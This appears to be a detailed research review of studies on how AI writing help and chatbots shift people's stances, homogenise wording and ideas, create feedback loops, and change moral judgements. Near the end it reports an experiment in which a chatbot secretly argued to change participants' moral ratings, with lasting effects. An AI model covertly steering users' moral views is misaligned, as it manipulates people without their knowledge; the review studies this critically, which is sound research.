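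The scores in AI-generated reviews may still be less informative than those in human reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed the same conference and estimated that an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% of the time with AI reviews. Part of that gap arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable.

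The best causal evidence comes from another conference, ICML. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that let them use models to understand papers and polish their reviews. On papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

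This is weak evidence about AI-written reviews, because even the permissive policy did not let reviewers delegate their judgement to AI, and many reviewers broke the rules. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. With so little difference in actual use, even an effect of half a point per AI-written review could go undetected.

### More extreme or more neutral?

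The finding about extremity comes from the political paragraphs, and the finding about neutrality comes from the essays on money. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain your opinion of a specific political proposal in a paragraph | Write an essay on whether money leads to happiness |
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the writer typed |
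| Measure of stance | Readers' ratings on a 100-point scale | A model's label: for, against or neutral |
| Comparison | The same writer with and without AI | 27 heavy users and 45 people who wrote alone |
| Sample | 1,501 British adults | 100 American native speakers of English |

The results most likely differ because the model had different information about the writer's position. In the political experiment, it always received a sign of that position. Given a rating of 85 out of 100, it can write a paragraph in favour and leave out doubts that the writer would have mentioned. In the essay experiment, people could ask the chatbot an open question. One participant who asked how money leads to happiness received a long list of considerations that began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". Pasting such an answer into an essay will make the writer sound neutral.

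The edits to the student essays fit this explanation. Those drafts already took a side, and the edits made some of them firmer. One student had listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits outweighed them. GPT-5 mini's revision kept the conclusion but replaced the objections with a brief remark that the technology was imperfect.

The questions also matter, because some invite a qualified answer more than others. "Up to a point" is a sensible answer to whether money leads to happiness, but a less natural reply to a proposal for compulsory vaccination.

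The two measures can also rise together. If an essay confidently insists that the truth lies in the middle, a model will label it neutral and readers will find its author sure of herself. Tone is separate from both. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that argumentative texts tended to become more neutral in tone when a Llama model rewrote them, but a calm paragraph can still argue for an extreme policy. This would fit the political paragraphs, whose writers seemed both less angry and more extreme.

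The result about neutrality may partly reflect who chose to use the chatbot heavily. The result about extremity is much more secure, because it comes from a larger experiment that compared each writer with herself. That result applies to people who already have an opinion and ask AI to express it. It remains uncertain whether AI makes people's writing more neutral when they have not yet formed an opinion. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same question and chatbot, and having a random half state their position to the chatbot before it helps them.

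### Changes of framing

The evidence about framing is more consistent than the evidence about stance. In the essays on money, heavy users relied less on their own experience and more on statistics and expert opinion than people who wrote alone, and their essays contained about half as many pronouns. Self-selection could explain some of this, but the models also removed many pronouns when they edited the student essays, where writers did not choose whether to use AI. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a similar change in personal stories, from recounting events towards reflecting on them from a distance.

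Suppose a tenant writes to her council about a rent cap and describes the week she received a rent rise she could not pay. If an AI version makes the changes found in these experiments, it will keep her position but replace her account of that week with average rents and hope for a solution.

The findings on emotion appear to conflict, probably because the methods differ. Readers of the political paragraphs saw less anger and disgust in the AI versions, but the models' general revisions of the student essays contained 24% to 38% more negative words and 37% to 54% more positive ones. A list of emotional words can count "fatal" as negative even in a calm sentence about an accident, whereas readers judge how the writer seems to feel.

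### What the writers believed

Neither project measured whether AI help changed the writers' own opinions. Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement with each proposal before writing, but report no rating afterwards. Abdulhai and colleagues asked about satisfaction, creativity and voice, and invited writers to comment on how well the essay reflected their views, but did not measure their views on money and happiness before or after. A heavy AI user who submitted a neutral essay may therefore have held a firm opinion throughout.

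The experiments with slanted assistants suggest that some writers' opinions would shift towards the position in the text. But those assistants pushed everyone in a group towards the same side. Ordinary assistants seem to push people further towards the side they already favour, so any changes in opinion could cancel out in a group average. To detect them, researchers would need to ask each writer for her opinion again after she had approved the AI's paragraph, and check whether it had moved further from the middle.

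## Studies of whether writing and ideas become more alike

AI help could make people's texts more alike without changing their opinions. Researchers call this homogenization, meaning that people's texts, ideas or judgements differ less from one another. It can be detected only by comparing people across a group. A resident may be happy with a chatbot's version of her letter to the council without knowing that fifty neighbours have sent similar ones. Röttger and colleagues found a related effect on readers, whose impressions of different writers varied less when AI had written the paragraphs.

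### Measuring similarity

The simplest measures count shared words and phrases. Suppose two residents write about the rent cap:

- "The cap lets my mother keep her flat."
- "Nobody will build homes here under a cap."

These sentences share one word out of eight. Each resident then asks a chatbot to polish the sentence:

- "The rent cap plays a crucial role in protecting local families."
- "The rent cap plays a crucial role in deterring local builders."

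Now they share nine words out of eleven, in the same order, so the wording has converged, but the residents' ideas differ as much as before.

Other measures use text embeddings, which place texts with similar content close together. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. It can be high for a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. But it also rises when texts share only a topic or tone, so the two polished sentences may score as very similar.

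Researchers can also sort texts by the idea each one expresses and count the ideas. A plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears a hundred times, so some researchers instead calculate an effective number, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each idea's share of the total. If ten letters make five arguments equally often, the effective number is 5. If eight letters make the same argument and the other two each make a unique one, the effective number is 1.9.

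### Early experiments with essays and stories

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with GPT-3, and 100 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

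The researchers had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how many words the lists for the same question shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was significant. The InstructGPT essays also made fewer distinct points. Under one of the rules for deciding when two points were the same, 88% of their points were unique, compared with 94% for essays written alone.

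The difference between the two models suggests that training on human feedback caused the convergence, as it probably caused the increased use of "delve". The sentences that people typed themselves did not become more alike, so the writers don't seem to have started writing like the model, at least within a single essay.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had a model supply ideas while people did the writing. Each of 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. The writers who scored as least creative on an earlier word test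 gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers as a whole get less variety.

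### Indian and American writers

If writers converge, they may converge on some people's style more than on others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For about half of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, although the researchers had not told it to favour American culture.

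The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). The reported p-value for this difference is too small, because the researchers counted 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations when only 118 people wrote them. But a program that guessed each writer's country from the text was also less accurate with the assistant (83.5%) than without it (90.6%).

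To see which group's style had shifted more towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays by writers who had the assistant with unassisted essays from the other country. The assistant moved Indian writers towards Americans' unassisted style (d = 0.22) more than it moved American writers towards Indians' (d = 0.12). The difference is modest, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance.

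The Indian participants chose mostly similar subjects with and without the assistant. Christmas was the topic of 3 of 24 festival essays written without it and 5 of 36 written with it, almost the same share. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but in groups this small that could easily be chance. Their descriptions changed more. Writing alone, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with the assistant, described family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". These examples can't show how large the change was, because the researchers selected them and different people wrote them.

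The largest effect was in the emails, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country. The program's accuracy on them fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than always guessing the larger group. This may have little to do with American culture. The assistant often suggested the stock phrase "finds you well", and if writers in both countries accept the same stock phrases, their emails will converge on the model's template.

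### Rewriting and signs of an author's moral values

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, is the largest study of homogenization. The researchers first looked at about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science preprint abstracts. They scored how complex each text's writing was and tracked the variance, or spread, of the scores.

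The spread narrowed in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, it had been narrowing more slowly in the abstracts and widening slightly in the news articles. The amount of AI-written text predicted the change in the Reddit stories but not in the news articles. The Reddit result is weak evidence because it depends on a 20-month delay in a series that covers only two years after the release.

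Sourati and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled test, in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance usually fell. It dropped by about half when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, but increased when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

The researchers then asked whether rewriting hides who an author is. For part of this work, they used 3,641 texts by people who had filled in a questionnaire on five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People who differ on these values tend to use different words. In the original texts, for example, people who cared more about purity used more religious words (a correlation of 0.206).

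Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on the original texts to predict whether an author placed high or low importance on each value, then applied them to versions that a language model had rewritten. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.640 to 0.578. Random guessing would score 0.521, so rewriting removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over chance.

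When a language model had rewritten the texts, the classifiers tended to predict stronger moral concern than the writers had reported (d = 0.61). In similar tests on other texts, they predicted lower empathy. A person who cares little about loyalty or purity may therefore appear to care more after a model edits her text. However, the classifiers had learned only from unedited writing, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliar prose. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover part of the lost information.

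To see which signs had disappeared, the researchers checked the correlations between authors' values and categories of words before and after rewriting. They highlight 13 links involving moral values. Seven were no longer statistically significant after rewriting:

| Moral value of the author | Links to word categories that remained | Links that were no longer significant |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Affiliation | Authority |
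| Fairness | None | Religion, authority |
| Loyalty | Affiliation, family | Friends, care |
| Authority | Social words | Friends |
| Purity | Family, religion | Sanctity |

"Erased", the term Sourati and colleagues use for such losses, is too strong for at least one of them. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends only fell from 0.075 to 0.060. A correlation of 0.060 in about 3,640 texts would normally be significant, and the confidence interval they report for it is centred on 0.055, so the calculation may contain an error. The link between purity and religious words did not weaken (0.206 before and 0.211 after).

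The accuracy results are therefore better evidence than the list of lost links. They show that rewriting makes a writer's moral values harder to infer from the text. The writers answered the questionnaire separately from the rewriting, so nothing in the study suggests that their values changed. The effect matters to anyone who uses text to learn what people care about. For example, if half the residents of a town polished their letters to the council with a chatbot, the council would get a poorer picture of how residents' values differ.

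### The argument that thought is converging

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that the convergence goes beyond style. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published their case as an opinion paper in March 2026, according to Grimmett's University of Southern California report, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*.

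They argue that language models reduce diversity of language, of perspective and of reasoning. Models learn to produce likely continuations, so they favour patterns that are common in their training text over rare ones, and those common patterns reflect rich, English-speaking populations. Millions of people then receive similar suggestions. Groups solve problems partly by combining different approaches, so a society whose members all reason alike may solve fewer problems.

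The review's example of diversity in reasoning predates language models. Children from the Menominee, a Native American people, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. The review's concern is that chatbots will teach everyone a single style of reasoning. Developers have had great success with prompts that make models reason in explicit steps, and the review suggests that people may come to treat step-by-step reasoning as the correct way to think.

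The evidence in the review by Sourati and colleagues is weaker for thought than for language. For language, the review cites measurements of real texts. For ideas, it cites an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas differed less between people. For reasoning, it mostly cites studies of how models reason, along with experiments on how people behave while they have access to a model. It cites no study in which people adopted a model's style of reasoning and kept it. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack long-term studies of reasoning and memory.

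### Code that looks alike but works differently

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that researchers have too often treated similar wording as evidence of similar ideas. Wording and ideas are hard to separate in prose, so he studied computer code, where the same method can appear under different names. He collected 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors try to build the best machine-learning model for a given task.

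One detail shows how strong a shared default can become. Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", an arbitrary starting value that makes the results repeatable. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9% did by May 2026. The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month and then grew by about 1.2. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the later rate, but his regression shows that this is the increase in the rate.)

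Burtch then used two measures of how much the submissions to each contest differed. One compared the literal text of the code, including the names of variables. The other used embeddings built for searching code, which respond more to what a program does. To check that the measures picked up different things, he tested them on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The embeddings grouped the programs by method, and the text measure grouped them by naming style.

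After ChatGPT's release, the text of the submitted programs became more alike, but Burtch found no significant convergence in approach. The programs converged most in routine parts such as variable names, data loading and plotting, and did not converge in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. The result was similar for people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot be due to newcomers who rely on AI.

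The finding on approach is less certain than the finding on wording. The average difference in wording shrank by 0.0017 a month relative to its earlier trend. For approach, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so approaches may have converged just as fast. Burtch's other measure, which estimates how many independent ways the submissions to a contest vary, gives stronger evidence against convergence in approach, because its interval allows only a very slight decline. However, in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, the submissions were somewhat closer in both wording and approach. The effect on approach was about half as large as the effect on wording.

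Burtch attributes this to people deciding some things themselves and delegating the rest. A Kaggle competitor tells the assistant which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the random seed, so the assistant fills in its usual value. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed. Someone writing a routine letter has less reason to be different and may let the assistant choose the argument too.

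### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its missing baseline

If people get their ideas from models, the variety of those ideas matters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also similar to one another, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared time to a river.

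Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question what these measurements mean, without disputing them. A score of 0.8 looks high because Jiang and colleagues compare it with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

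The remaining effect is smaller. In one of the original tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that its unrelated pairs are a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

The most important gap is that Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. If most people would do so when asked, a model that does the same is reproducing human habits rather than narrowing them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

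Schaeffer and colleagues also show that *Artificial Hivemind* was wrong to report two main clusters of metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. When they had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% a weaver or something similar. The rest were spread over many other comparisons, so models can produce alternatives. Prompting for something unexpected helped a little. It reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

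### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that AI help makes people's wording more alike. The effect appears in experiments with essays, in controlled rewriting and in Kaggle code, and Burtch's criticism also supports the claim.

Whether people's ideas become more alike seems to depend on what the model supplies. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for plots and wrote more similar stories. Padmakumar and He's writers accepted whole continuations of their arguments and made fewer distinct points. Burtch's programmers apparently chose their own methods and kept most of their variety. Differences in what people delegated to the model would explain all three results, but no single experiment compares these uses. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning people to get help with either their ideas or their wording on the same task. The two writing experiments also used models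 from 2023 or earlier and measured ideas indirectly, through embeddings and words shared by summaries.

Models repeat themselves, but nobody has supplied human answers to these requests to test whether the models' answers are narrower than people's. It also remains a hypothesis that people now think more alike even when they are not using AI. Participants in the experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Agarwal and colleagues did not write again later without the model. In each session, Padmakumar and He's writers wrote one essay alone and one with each model, in random order, so many wrote alone after using a model. But the main comparison pools all the essays written alone, regardless of order, so it does not show whether any habits carried over.

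### The feedback loop

Some researchers fear that homogenization will reinforce itself. People pick up some patterns from what models write and use them in their own texts. Developers train later models on those texts, and these models pass the patterns on to more people. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this could end in lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and contrary evidence can hardly shift it. They support the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations.

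In the mathematical model, many people try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many fewer homes builders will put up under the rent cap. Each person gathers some evidence and tells an AI what she believes. The AI pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the AI, so she counts her own evidence twice. She then tells the AI her more confident belief, and the cycle repeats.

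What happens next depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 0.1 means giving the other's stated certainty a tenth of its face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone reaches the truth eventually if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above 1, the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. New evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but the double-counted confidence grows exponentially, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, this happens when trust on both sides is above 0.1. The threshold is less alarming because people may trust an AI less when its opinion comes from a larger crowd, and because they can check facts elsewhere.

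For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had the small model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 artificial people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the artificial people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce lock-in among copies of a language model that keep consulting an authority and never receive new evidence, but it does not show that people would behave this way.

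The observations are more ambiguous. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models on another website over a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. After each of three switches to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

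Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different requests because it is better at certain tasks. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor record of their beliefs. Most importantly, the data do not show that the new versions learned from people influenced by the old ones, which would make the process a loop.

A model's habits can enter later training data without people adopting them first, as OpenAI found with the word "goblin". The company then filtered the word out, which shows that developers can interrupt this loop when they notice it.

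Even if a language model is continually retrained on its users' writing, the users need not become more and more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) treats each writer's style as a compromise between her preferred style and the language model's. Suppose one writer would naturally make 20% of her sentences long, another 60%, and the language model 80%. If both writers move halfway towards the language model, they reach 50% and 70%, and the gap between them halves from 40 points to 20. If the developer then keeps retraining the language model on their writing, it drifts to 40%, the average of their natural styles, and the writers settle at 30% and 50%, still 20 points apart. Under the paper's assumptions, using a shared assistant narrows the differences between writers, and retraining shifts their common style without narrowing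 those differences further. A personalized assistant that learns mainly from its own user can preserve more of the variety.

Thejaswi and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than Qiu and colleagues because they assume that writers always keep their own preferences, whereas Qiu and colleagues assume that people mistake the AI's report for new evidence. Neither team tested its assumption on people. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, which would show how far people's own ideas shift over months of use. Only developers can check how people's writing affects later models, because only they know what text those models are trained on.

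## Experiments on moral judgements and values

If people pick up moral views from chatbots, it matters which views the chatbots express and whether competing products express the same ones.

### What the models bring

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared how 21 models from six companies judge breaches of moral "foundations", the psychologists' term for values such as care, fairness and sanctity (or purity). Each model rated how wrong 116 actions were on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the actions breached one foundation. For example, a student copying a classmate's exam answers breached fairness, and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year breached loyalty.

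Compared with a representative sample of Americans who had rated the same actions, the models on average judged breaches of care and fairness more harshly and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. American liberals lean the same way. At most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

Kirgis also compared the models' explanations with lists of words for each foundation's virtues and vices, such as "care" and "harm". The two Grok models from xAI used less language of care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who ask different chatbots moral questions may therefore read somewhat different moral vocabulary. But this measure would miss differences in what the models call fair, since two models could talk about fairness equally often and still disagree on that.

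A model's moral profile also depends on how researchers test it. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models compare pairs of people, each described by one good or bad act, and say who was morally better. Acts related to authority got the highest average score from eight of the ten models, and acts related to sanctity got the lowest from all ten. These averages partly reflect which acts the researchers collected under each heading, so they don't show that the models value authority most. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also assigned blame differently when researchers told the same dilemma from another point of view or changed the order of the verdict and explanation.

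Moral profiles also change between versions of a model, so someone who regularly asks ChatGPT for moral advice could get quite different advice after an update. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each question 1,000 times to two OpenAI models released months apart. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing the man. The newer o1-mini recommended diverting the trolley 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1%.

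### Early experiments with trolley problems

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, researchers began testing whether people follow moral advice from language models. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed each American participant one of these answers, then asked for the participant's own verdict. In the footbridge version, where saving the five requires pushing a man off a bridge, 63% of people who had read advice to push him said that doing so was right, compared with 25% of people who had read the opposite advice. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have reached the same verdict without any advice.

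The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it. Everybody received advice, so the experiment also doesn't show how far either piece of advice moved people from what they would have said alone.

ChatGPT's arguments seem to have made little difference. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up with 1,269 people in which some of the answers gave only the recommendation, without the arguments. With the arguments, 70% of people advised to push the man approved of pushing him, compared with 27% of people advised against it. Without them, the figures were 77% and 23%. The researchers suggest that people find dilemmas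 unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by a model's reasons from deferring to the model. They argue that being convinced can support a person's moral growth, while deferring can prevent or even reverse it. People who follow a model's recommendation when it gives no reasons cannot have been convinced in this sense.

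People also change verdicts they have already given. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 adults in Japan for their verdicts, then showed them a counterargument from ChatGPT. In the original trolley dilemma 32% reversed their verdict, and in the footbridge version 37% did. Less confident participants were more likely to reverse. All the participants saw a counterargument, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice.

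### Chatbots that reason from duties or outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked for a change across many dilemmas. They set up one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist and another to reason as a utilitarian. Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects moral rules or duties, even when breaking a rule would do more good. Utilitarians judge it by its consequences for everyone's well-being. If a council had promised landlords never to cap rents, a deontologist might say it must keep its word, while a utilitarian would ask whether a cap would leave people better off overall.

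Someone may approve of pushing the man because she wants to save five lives or because she doesn't much mind killing, so her verdict on one dilemma doesn't reveal which outlook led to it. To separate the two, the researchers used process dissociation, with 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. In ten of them, the harm would bring a large benefit, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so someone with either outlook would reject it.

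The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*. This gives two equations:

share of harms rejected when the outlooks agree = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

share of harms rejected when the outlooks conflict = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten harms when the outlooks agree and six of the ten when they conflict. Then *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and *D* is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. If she later rejects nine and three, *U* doubles to 0.6 and *D* falls only to 0.75, so the main change is that she gives more weight to outcomes. If she instead rejects six and three, *U* stays at 0.3 and *D* drops to 0.43, so she objects less to harm itself. In both cases, she rejects three of the ten harms when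 the outlooks conflict.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots, usually for two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table gives average scores, standardized so that 0 is roughly the average for the whole experiment and 1 is a typical difference between people.

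| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duties | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Duties | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The chatbot that reasoned from duties strengthened people's inclination to judge by duties, and the one that reasoned from outcomes strengthened their inclination to judge by outcomes. Neither had a significant effect on the other inclination. After two weeks, about 72% of the gain for duties and 81% of the gain for outcomes remained. The two declines were similar in size (0.23 for duties and 0.16 for outcomes), but Lyu and colleagues conclude that only the effect on duties faded, because only that decline was statistically significant.

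The second experiment added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Among 274 Americans, the duty-based chatbot strengthened the inclination towards duties (d = 0.77) and weakened the inclination towards outcomes (d = −0.75). The outcome-based chatbot strengthened the inclination towards outcomes (d = 0.67) and hardly affected the inclination towards duties.

These effects are large, but the participants had discussed all 20 dilemmas in the test with the chatbot. They may have accepted its answer to each one without adopting its outlook, and two weeks later they may have remembered some of their earlier judgements. Lyu and colleagues argue that two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory, but using new dilemmas in the follow-up would have been a better safeguard.

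The researchers also asked participants in the second experiment about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory organ donation, limits on gun ownership and the death penalty. They estimate that the duty-based chatbot, by strengthening participants' inclination towards duties, reduced agreement with the policies by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant effect for ten of the 11. The policies don't belong to one political side, but all of them were new, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are anxious not to do wrong prefer to leave things as they are. They expected no such effect from the outcome-based chatbot, because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be, and they found none.

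The policy result is less certain than the result for the dilemmas. The estimates combine the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the association between those inclinations and policy views. The researchers randomized only the chatbots, so that association may not be causal. For example, cautious people may reject both harmful actions and new policies, even if neither attitude causes the other. Comparing policy support directly between the chatbot and control groups would be more convincing.

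### A chatbot told to change people's ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a poorly performing relative. The study recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight cases for immorality and deserved punishment, on scales from 1 to 9. After rating a case, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again.

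For four of the cases, the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's rating while discussing the case. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the cases again.

The average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for severity, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but neither change during that period was statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no growth.

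The design also makes it hard to say how much of the change came from persuasion. People's ratings vary from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time (regression to the mean). The chatbot always tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, so this regression would look like persuasion.

To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the neutral cases into those with high and low first ratings. Straight after the conversations, ratings had moved only in the cases that the chatbot had argued about, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral cases fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of cases also narrowed,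 so part of the lasting change would probably have happened without the chatbot.

Discussion itself could also explain some of the immediate effect. Thinking about a case for five minutes may make anyone's rating more moderate, and the neutral conversations gave people no chance to do that. Choosing the chatbot's side at random, regardless of the person's first rating, would deal with both problems.

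A sample of 53 is enough to detect a large immediate effect, because each person's ratings after persuasion are compared with their own ratings after neutral conversations. But the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect with any precision. Only 26 people contributed to the result for severity, since the others who returned had rated none of the relevant cases low enough. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because smaller estimates would not have reached statistical significance. All the participants came through one university, and there were only eight cases.

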